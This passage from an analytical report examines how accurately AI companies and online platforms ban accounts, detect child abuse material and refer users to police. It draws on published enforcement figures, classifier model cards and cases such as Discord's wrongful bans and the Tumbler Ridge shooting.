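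Wrongful bans could do as much harm by discouraging legitimate questions as by closing innocent people's accounts. With review, the service in the running example wrongly bans 500 people, at a total cost of about $50,000 if each ban costs $100 on average. Suppose news of these bans leads 1 in 1,000 innocent users to give up on one legitimate question, and an answer would have been worth $5 to each of them. That would cost another $50,000. A service could look for this effect by checking whether harmless questions about sensitive subjects become rarer after a widely reported ban, compared with questions about cooking or travel.

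## Error and enforcement figures from services that screen at scale

For each half-year, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts banned, appeals received and bans overturned. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) starts the series with the counts for late 2024. The percentages below were calculated for this report from Anthropic's rounded figures.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals as share of bans | Overturned share of appeals | Overturned share of bans |
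|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| July–December 2024 | 1,100,000 | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11,400,000 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In early 2026, bans rose about eightfold and overturned bans rose about 25-fold. An appeal was roughly three times as likely to succeed as six months earlier.

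### Why 0.37% is not an error rate

The last column doesn't show how often Anthropic bans someone by mistake. It isn't a false-positive rate, because the table doesn't include the number of innocent accounts. It also isn't a guide to the positive predictive value (PPV), because the table doesn't show how many of the 96.5% of bans that nobody appealed were mistaken.

Anthropic also decides the appeals against its own bans, so if its reviewers repeat the original mistake, the ban stands and counts as correct. Some reversals may be second chances for people who did break a rule.

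The 42,000 reversals could result from very different numbers of wrongful bans, depending on what share of wrongly banned users appealed and won. The next table varies that share and assumes that Anthropic reinstated only innocent users.

| Innocent users who appeal | Their appeals that succeed | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 80% | 105,000 | 0.9% |
| 10% | 80% | 525,000 | 4.6% |
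| 5% | 50% | 1,680,000 | 15% |

Even in the last row, 85% of the bans would be correct, compared with 8% in the running example. But a ban counts as "correct" here if the user broke any rule, such as a term of service or the restriction on unsupported countries. Banning a student in an unsupported country who uses Claude for homework is correct in this sense, but it averts little or no harm and the student loses a useful tool. If most of the 11.4 million bans were like this, the average harm averted per ban, *b*, could be close to zero even if Anthropic made very few mistakes.

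### Looking for the cause of the 2026 jump

Anthropic gives no reason for the increase, and none of the obvious explanations is enough by itself.

One possible explanation is a change in what Anthropic counts. In August 2025 it listed only violations of its Usage Policy as grounds for a ban. By January 2026 it had added violations of its consumer and commercial terms and its rules on supported regions. But the wider wording already applied to the figures for late 2025, when there were only 1.45 million bans.

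Industrial copying is another example. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training their own models. These relatively few accounts produced more than 16 million exchanges, or roughly 670 each. If Anthropic banned all of them in early 2026, they made up 0.2% of the accounts it banned in that period.

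Anthropic expanded its systems for finding and restricting rule-breakers in August and September 2026, after the period had ended, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), which summarises the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. Growth in the number of users must explain some of the increase, but to explain all of it, that number would have had to grow about eightfold in half a year.

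Anthropic may have closed millions of accounts that programs had opened in bulk. This is the most reassuring possibility, since most of the banned accounts would not have belonged to a real person. The share of banned users who appealed should then have fallen, but it hardly changed. Fraudsters can also file appeals in bulk, however, so the steady share doesn't rule out this explanation.

A lower threshold would fit the figures better, because it would produce more bans, a larger share of them mistaken, and so more successful appeals. One faulty batch of bans that Anthropic later reversed, or a more generous appeals team, would also fit. An outsider can't tell which explanation is right without a breakdown of the bans by reason and month.

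### Rule-breakers as customers

The same filing also bears on the base rate. Anthropic estimates that customers who violated its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, before it restricted or closed their accounts.

The share of money that comes from violators is therefore hundreds of times the 1 in 10,000 in the running example. Their share of accounts could still be small if a few heavy users pay most of that money. The estimate also depends on the detection systems whose accuracy is in question. It leaves out violators Anthropic hasn't found, and presumably includes any customers it has wrongly classed as violators.

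The filing shows that correct bans also cost the company money. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic warned that stricter enforcement could slow its growth and that some users may return through replacement accounts. With 5% or more of revenue at stake, a company has a reason to ban too little. People who worry about wrongful bans often assume the opposite bias, that a company will ban too readily because innocent users bear the harm. A ban total would not reveal either bias.

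### Mistakes by category

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has a better method for counting errors. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) defines this measure as the number of posts and other items that its systems or reviewers removed although they broke no rule. Meta estimates precision (PPV) for each type of harm and combines it with the number of removals:

False-positive volume = sum over categories of (removals × (1 − precision))

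Separate estimates for each category matter because the categories differ so much in size. Meta acts on hundreds of millions of items of Facebook spam each quarter, but on fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. Suppose it removes 300 million spam items with a precision of 99% and 8 million violent items with a precision of 80% (both precisions are invented). It then makes 3 million mistakes on spam and 1.6 million on violence, and its overall precision is 98.5%. Applying that overall figure to the violence category would give about 120,000 mistakes, roughly a thirteenth of the actual number in this example.

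Anthropic's ban total could combine millions of easy decisions about fake accounts with a few thousand difficult ones about weapons or hacking. The overall error rate could therefore be low even if many of the difficult decisions were wrong.

Meta's method has a similar gap. When a category has too few samples for a reliable estimate, Meta uses the precision of the nearest larger group. Rare and serious violations are most likely to have too few samples, and reviewers may find them harder to judge than the common violations that make up most of the larger group. Meta's measure also counts removed content instead of closed accounts. Closing an account can do more harm than removing a post, because the user may lose years of messages and photographs.

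### Reports of child abuse images

Companies give more detail about child sexual abuse material (CSAM) than about other misuse. In the United States they send their reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to police forces around the world.

Anthropic reported 421 pieces of content to NCMEC in late 2024, 613 in early 2025 and 5,005 in late 2025. For early 2026 it gives a count of reports instead, 15,079. In the first two periods Anthropic described using only hash-matching, but by the third it was also using classifiers that look for new images. So the rise may reflect better detection more than a change in what users upload. ROOST, which provides free safety software, makes the same point about hotlines' figures in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), where it expects reports to rise as more organisations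 get detection tools, even if the amount of abuse stays the same.

In Anthropic's 2026 figures, hash-matching led to 12,614 reports and the classifier to 2,018, while another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking and similar dangers. The remaining 254 reports have no category. A hash match is strong evidence because somebody has already identified the image as abuse. The classifier judges images that nobody has checked, so the base-rate problem applies to it in full. Its PPV would be easy to calculate if NCMEC or the police said how many of the 2,018 reports they had confirmed.

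### OpenAI's image classifier

In November 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document describing how a model was built and how well it works, for a new classifier that looks for CSAM. According to ROOST, it was the first model card for a classifier of this kind. OpenAI trained and evaluated the classifier with NCMEC's help and offers it free to approved organisations, which must have a way to review what it flags.

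A classifier with high precision on a test set can have much lower precision on real traffic, according to the model card. OpenAI therefore also compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). An image flagged by the new classifier would therefore be about twice as likely to show abuse as one flagged by the existing tool.

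These two results are equivalent. If 52 flags now contain as many abusive images as 100 did before, precision has risen by a factor of 100/52, or about 1.9. Since the new tool's precision can't exceed 100%, the old tool's was at most about 52%, so at least about 48% of its flags were wrong.

How much innocent users gain depends on where precision started. The next table shows three possibilities for every 10,000 images the old tool flagged.

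| Old precision | New precision | Wrong flags before | Wrong flags now | Reduction |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 10% | 9,500 | 4,700 | 51% |
| 20% | 38% | 8,000 | 3,200 | 60% |
| 40% | 77% | 6,000 | 1,200 | 80% |

In all three cases the improvement is free of the usual trade-off, because sensitivity hardly changes.

Three companies that tried the classifier early reported results that can't be directly compared. At fal, which hosts image and video generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. This is the classifier's precision for only the highest scores, and some of the other 28% may have broken a different rule. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban, a rate that also depends on how strict the company is. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This is its sensitivity,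 which would be just as high if most of its flags were wrong.

The classifier also misses some children much more often than others. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that it flagged 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. Out of 1,000 such images from each group, it would miss 387 of Black children and between 97 and 155 of children in each other group. An average over all groups would hide this difference, just as an average false-positive rate hides the rate for chemists.

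Rodriguez and colleagues add that the test images may not be representative and that US racial categories are a poor measure of physical appearance. A gap in sensitivity also doesn't show whether innocent family photographs of Black children are flagged too often or too seldom. Determining that would require false-positive rates for each group.

They praise OpenAI for publishing the gap, since other developers may have the same problem and not disclose it. At least one of them, Camille François, works with ROOST, OpenAI's partner at the launch, but their argument is sound regardless of who makes it. Operators who know about the gap can lower their threshold or add reviews instead of trusting the average.

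OpenAI announced a milder account action on the same day. When someone tries to find abusive material, ChatGPT shows a warning with information about where to get help, removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, closure or a report to the authorities. In an earlier description of its child-safety work, OpenAI said it reported every upload of or request for such material and immediately banned the account. If the classifier wrongly flags a social worker's question, for example, a 24-hour pause does far less harm than a ban.

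### What police do with the reports

Several European police forces have counted how many of the reports they receive from NCMEC concern a crime. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received about 206,000 reports in 2024 and found roughly 106,000 of them (52%) relevant under German criminal law. The Swiss federal police have said that around four-fifths of the reports they receive are not criminally relevant.

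The Irish Council for Civil Liberties obtained more detailed figures from the Irish police, who received 4,192 reports in 2020. The police confirmed 852 (20%) as abuse material and classed 471 (11%) as false positives. The council objected that the police had kept data about people they had already cleared, so the harm to those people continued after an officer recognised that the report was false.

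A report can be irrelevant to the police for reasons unrelated to the classifier. The image may be legal in one country and illegal in another, or the internet provider may have deleted the records that would identify the sender. Critics of automated scanning sometimes count every report that leads nowhere as a false positive, which would put the PPV at 52% in Germany and about 20% in Switzerland and Ireland. The difference is large in Ireland, where police confirmed only a fifth of the reports but called only a ninth of them false.

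The figures can also overstate the share of reports that are correct. A report can be relevant under criminal law without leading to a conviction, and some of the people reported will turn out to be innocent. Many reports also come from hash-matching, which should be more precise than a classifier, so the share of correct reports among those that rest on a classifier alone could be well below the national averages.

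In 2023, the European Commission reported on a temporary EU law that lets messaging services scan private messages for child sexual abuse material. It found the data insufficient to say definitively whether the scanning was proportionate, though it saw no indication that it was disproportionate. Companies and governments had supplied incomplete figures that couldn't be matched with each other, so after more than two years of scanning under the law, the Commission could not do the calculation that the net-benefit formula requires.

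### Two hundred police referrals

OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, and that these were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, lists what the announcement left out: which countries received the referrals, how many concerned a threat to a specific person, how many led to an arrest, how the total compared with earlier quarters, and how many users or conversations it came from.

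The 200 referrals can't be judged without knowing their outcomes. Suppose 10 of them each stopped a serious attack and the other 190 sent police to harmless people. The break-even ratio would be 19 unnecessary police visits per attack stopped, which most people would accept to prevent a murder. They might not accept it if officers had arrived with guns drawn, or if the 10 supposed attackers had only been fantasising. The number of dangerous users whom OpenAI did not refer is also missing.

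OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news reports. One is about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his young son and attack police officers. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI passed on his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

A referral may well have saved a child's life in this case, but that isn't yet proven. According to these dates, he had been in custody since about 20 June, so the referral that led to his arrest was probably not among the 200 from the third quarter.

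OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo notes that it has not committed to particular figures, such as referrals by country or account bans. It has promised anonymised examples, which help readers understand how a threat develops but can't show how often the company is right. The same is true of the detailed cases that AI companies already publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that its cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse.

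### What an outsider would need

To estimate net harm, somebody outside the company needs separate figures for each kind of misuse and each account action.

| Figure to publish | What an outsider could work out |
|---|---|
| Accounts screened, flagged and actioned | The scale of each kind of decision |
| Random audit of actioned accounts | PPV, and so the break-even ratio of *b* to *c* |
| Random audit of accounts not actioned, flagged and unflagged | Missed misuse, and so base rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate |
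| Share of banned users who return | How much harm a correct ban really averts |
| Type of customer and time until a wrongful action ends | Harm to innocent users |
| Outcomes of police referrals | Benefit and harm of the most serious action |
| Staff hours and computing costs | Cost of screening |

The audit of bans would take the least work of these. Independent reviewers could examine 1,000 of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans, chosen at random, without knowing the reason for each ban or whether the user had appealed. If they found 30 mistakes, the estimated error rate would be 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.1% to 4.3%. That would mean roughly 240,000 to 490,000 wrongful bans, a far narrower range than the one based on appeal figures. At ten minutes a case, the audit would take one person about a month. Each serious category would need its own sample, because 1,000 random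 bans might include none for biological weapons.

Auditing unflagged accounts is much harder, because a random sample of 10,000 would probably contain none of the running example's 100 undetected misusers. Auditors can do better by sampling more heavily from accounts that scored just below the threshold. If 80 of the 100 were among the 100,000 highest-scoring unflagged accounts, a sample of 10,000 from that group would contain about eight. From those eight, the auditors could estimate that the group contained between 35 and 160 misusers. They would still learn almost nothing about the 20 with low scores, who may include the most skilled. For those, the company would need other evidence, such as victims' complaints or another service's bans.

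Reading unflagged conversations also invades the privacy of people who have given no cause for suspicion. The auditors could reduce this by screening the sample with a different AI model and reading only the conversations it flags, but they would then miss any misuse it didn't flag.

Companies have reasons to keep such figures private. Misusers could use published sensitivity figures for each category to find where the classifier is weakest, and Rodriguez and colleagues observe that companies that are open can attract criticism and even liability. ROOST describes a "tragedy of first movers", in which nobody wants to publish first. Security is a strong reason not to publish sensitivity, though a company could give it to auditors in confidence. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the PPV of past bans, because knowing that 3% of fraud bans were mistaken doesn't help anyone commit fraud.

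The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online services to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. But Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the features of Claude.ai that fall within the law's scope, and only for users in the EU. The 11.4 million bans are not limited to those features or users, so an error rate from that report would not necessarily apply to them.

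## Single cases of mistaken bans and missed warnings

Journalists and the companies have published enough detail about a few cases to show whether the flag, the review, the action or the appeal went wrong, which ban totals can't show.

### When a review does not protect the user

Between May and July 2026 Discord, a chat service with more than 200 million monthly users, wrongly banned over 8,000 accounts. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* quotes the company's explanation. Discord compares uploads with known harmful material and flags those that are similar, which sometimes catches a harmless image. While a staff member reviews the flag, the system should only pause the user's uploads. A bug instead banned the account and kept the ban in place after the reviewer had cleared the image.

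Users had instead blamed grid-like pictures for the bans. Some had lost their accounts after posting chessboards or Minecraft screenshots, and one claimed that Discord's AI treated any square grid as malicious. But The Verge's *Discord accidentally banned over 8,000 people for posting grids* reports that Discord's chief technology officer linked only about 200 of the bans to grid-like pictures and about 8,000 to other harmless images. The OECD's AI-generated summary, *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users*, attributes the bans to flags that bypassed human review. But if Discord's account is right, people did review the images, and their decisions had no effect.

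In the running example, a bug like this would ban all 9,999 flagged innocent users instead of 500. Testing the classifier or the reviewers would not reveal the problem, because both could be working as well as before. A daily count of accounts still banned after reviewers had cleared them probably would. The bans had been going on since May. Discord acknowledged them after a week of complaints, on 7 July, the date in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026). Discord says it has reinstated everyone, though X users dispute this in a note attached to its announcement.

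Meta's problems also involve appeals. OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Wrongly Bans Thousands of Instagram and Facebook Users*, another AI-generated summary, describes a wave of suspensions in 2025 in which Meta falsely accused people of child exploitation. Meta admitted some errors but denied a widespread problem, and reversed some of the bans after journalists asked about them. These mistakes were worse than an ordinary lost account because the users also feared a visit from the police.

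In March 2026 Meta announced that AI would take over more of the decisions about accounts and appeals. That month it told Camille Hanson, who taught English to nearly a million followers, that she had broken its rules on fraud. Her automated appeal failed within a week, and Meta told her she could not request another review. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of her case and others. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for human review of appeals.

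Meta replied that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools had banned all five accounts the Times asked about. Those five bans are therefore no evidence against the new tools. But the claimed improvement doesn't settle whether machines should handle appeals too. Suppose automated review cut the 500 wrongful bans in the running example by 13%, to 435. Human appeals left 300 of the original 500 innocent users banned. If half of the 435 appealed, an automated appeal system would have to reinstate about 62% of those who appealed to leave only 300 banned. It could easily reinstate fewer if it worked like the system that wrongly banned them.

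### Right about the evidence, wrong about the user

In another of the Times's cases, hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, and Meta deleted the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. If the hackers had posted such material, the classifier could have classified the images correctly, and Meta's error would have been to hold Rodney responsible. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to a US regulator and wrote to Meta's staff on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the Times intervened.

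Better image recognition would not prevent this kind of mistake, and it would not have helped a father in San Francisco whose case The New York Times reported in August 2022. His toddler had a swollen groin, and a nurse asked for photographs for a doctor to review before a video appointment. The father took them on an Android phone, which copied them to Google's servers. Google's system flagged them as child sexual abuse material, and Google closed his account and reported him.

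The system had correctly detected a naked child, and an abuser's pictures might have looked much the same. The appointment and the nurse's request made this case different, but the image didn't show either. The father explained this in his appeal, which Google rejected. The San Francisco police investigated and concluded that he had committed no crime, but Google still would not restore the account.

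The police ran the better second test that the National Research Council could not find for polygraphs, because they could look at evidence beyond the photographs. Google gained nothing from this test because it didn't change its decision when the result came back. A service that reports people to the police could automatically reopen a case when the police clear someone. This would sometimes reinstate a guilty person whom the police had failed to catch, so the service might still want a reviewer to look at the police's reasons.

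### A suspension that people blamed on AI

On 28 November 2026 a developer called Noah posted a screenshot showing that Google had disabled his account. He had been trying to complete an identity check for Antigravity, Google's AI coding app. Millions of people saw the post, and many developers concluded that they could lose their email and photographs for breaking a rule on an AI product. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) quotes one developer who was "terrified" of using a Gemini subscription and another who expected to avoid Google's models for months.

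Google restored the account within a day. It later said that systems that look for hijacked accounts had suspended it by mistake, and that the suspension had "nothing to do with AI usage". It also said that it normally responds to misuse of Gemini or Antigravity by warning the user first and then disabling only that service. Outsiders can't check this explanation, but it is consistent with the suspension happening during an identity check.

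If Google is right, this case is not evidence about its misuse classifiers, though people treated it as evidence. Their mistake still did harm, because it made developers who had broken no rule afraid to use the product. Google could have prevented some of that fear by telling Noah immediately why it had suspended the account. When a company gives no reason for a suspension, users have to guess which activities could get them suspended, and they may give up harmless ones.

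The right remedy also depends on the cause. A hijacking alert is meant to protect the account's owner, who can often resolve a mistake by proving their identity, so Google is expanding its use of text messages to verify owners. A text message would not help the father in San Francisco, because Google already knew who he was.

A second complaint, from another developer, Ed Andersen, spread at the same time. He said that a failed attempt to buy fried chicken had frozen his Google Payments account, which stopped his advertising income and then his YouTube earnings. Some people who repeated the story wrote as if he had lost his whole Google account, which he had not claimed. Even so, one flag on a payment had led to three restrictions, so the false positive did much more harm than a declined purchase alone would have.

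### The account banned before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an attacker killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in one of Canada's worst school shootings. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account more than seven months earlier. It had considered telling the police but did not, as Fortune (2026) and CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reported.

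| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | An automated system flags the account; OpenAI's staff review and ban it, but the company does not tell the police |
| August 2025 | OpenAI publishes a short description of when it may refer users to the police |
| Several months before February 2026 | OpenAI starts revising its criteria with outside experts |
| 10 February 2026 | The attack |
| 26 February 2026 | OpenAI tells the Canadian government that it would now refer the account |
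| 28 April 2026 | OpenAI publishes the more flexible criteria |
| September 2026 | Victims bring new lawsuits, and British Columbia sues too |

The classifier worked in this case, and the review worked to the extent that it led to a ban. In a letter to a Canadian minister, O'Leary (2026), a vice president of OpenAI, wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a similar threshold, under which OpenAI might refer a case if reviewers found an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". That text appeared two months after the ban, so the internal rule in June may have differed.

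The rule OpenAI published in April 2026 still requires the risk to be imminent. The main change is that reviewers no longer need evidence that the user discussed a target, a means and a time. The wording also changed from "may refer" to "notify", which leaves less discretion not to report such a risk once reviewers have found it.

According to O'Leary, OpenAI would refer the same account under the new criteria, though that is easier to say after the attack. The attack came more than seven months after the ban, so to refer the account in June 2025, reviewers would have had to treat a distant danger as imminent or see signs of a nearer one. But OpenAI had begun loosening its criteria before the attack, so the change was not purely a reaction to it.

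The victims' lawyers, by contrast, allege that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Canadian police, but that the company's global affairs team overruled them, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article by Edelson, a law firm for the plaintiffs, states that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and that some wanted to contact the police. British Columbia is also suing OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities, as Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

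The right remedy depends on which account is correct. If the reviewers followed a rule that was too strict, looser criteria would help. If they reached the right conclusion and executives overruled them, looser criteria might change nothing. OpenAI would then need to let its investigators decide without the public relations staff. A court may establish which happened.

The ban also failed to stop the attacker from using ChatGPT, because she opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising people who return after a ban for violence, but the company discovered this account only after the authorities had released her name. If OpenAI had connected the two accounts earlier, its reviewers would have known that any new talk of violence came from someone already banned for it, and was therefore more likely to be a real threat.

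### Reporting more people to the police

Many people who will never hurt anyone write about violence without naming a target or a date. They include novelists, angry teenagers and people frightened by their own thoughts. A rule that reports a future attacker because of such writing will also report many of these harmless people. Suppose OpenAI's staff review 20,000 accounts a year for signs of violence, and 10 belong to people who will attack someone. All figures in the next table are invented.

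| Evidence required for a report | Attackers reported | Harmless people reported | Harmless people per attacker |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A target, a means and a time | 3 | 57 | 19 |
| Serious talk of violence | 7 | 1,393 | 199 |

The looser rule catches four more attackers but also reports 1,336 more harmless people, or 334 for each extra attacker. A company that switched to it after a tragedy would know which attackers the stricter rule had missed, but it would have no similar list of the harmless people that rule had correctly left alone.

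The looser rule may still be better. If the police stopped just one of the four extra attackers, there would be 1,336 unnecessary reports for each attack prevented. OpenAI defended its decision by saying that officers who arrived unannounced could distress a young person. Distress alone is a weak objection when the alternative is a murder. A stronger objection is that visits could go badly wrong. If each report led to a visit and 1 visit in 1,000 ended in a death, the extra visits needed to prevent one attack would on average kill more than one person. At 1 in 100,000, the visits would be worth making even to prevent an attack with a single victim.

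OpenAI could also try to catch more attackers while reporting fewer harmless people than a looser rule would. Mental health and behavioural experts now help it assess difficult cases, and they may be able to tell a fantasy from a plan where ordinary reviewers can't. Recognising returning users more reliably would give reviewers more evidence. These improvements can't help when an attacker's conversations are no different from a harmless person's.

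Milder measures avoid some of the problem because nobody has to decide that the user is dangerous. Rijo describes several that OpenAI announced in October 2026. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and give teenagers less practical information about weapons. It will also be able to end a conversation in which someone keeps returning to the idea of hurting another person. A novelist may find these limits annoying, but they are much less harmful than a police visit. They may not stop a determined attacker, who can look elsewhere, so they can only supplement a referral rule.

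### Why cases do not give rates

The people in these stories are not typical of those who lose accounts. Hanson had nearly a million followers, Rodney had the help of a newspaper, and Noah's post reached millions. As Sharma points out, most people in Noah's position have only the appeal form. The number of news stories therefore doesn't show how many innocent people a service has banned. Five stories could come from a service that wrongly banned 50 people, if 1 in 10 of them reached a journalist, or from one that wrongly banned 500,000, if 1 in 100,000 did.

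Discord is a partial exception because it could count the accounts its bug had affected. But its total of about 8,400 covers only that bug, which users happened to notice, and excludes any ordinary mistakes by its reviewers.

Missed attackers are much more likely to become news than correct decisions. After a mass shooting, reporters and police investigate the attacker's online activity. When a referral stops an attack, there may be little to report, and often nobody can be sure the person would have gone through with it. The companies know of more successes than the public does, but they choose which ones to describe.

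The Tumbler Ridge case can't show how dangerous a user with similar conversations is. Estimating that would require following everyone OpenAI banned for such conversations around June 2025 but did not report to the police. If one in 100 of them went on to kill, most people would probably want such users reported. If it was one in 20,000, the case for reporting them all would be far weaker. An independent body could measure this by matching the banned accounts with later criminal records, though it would need the names of thousands of people OpenAI had decided not to report.
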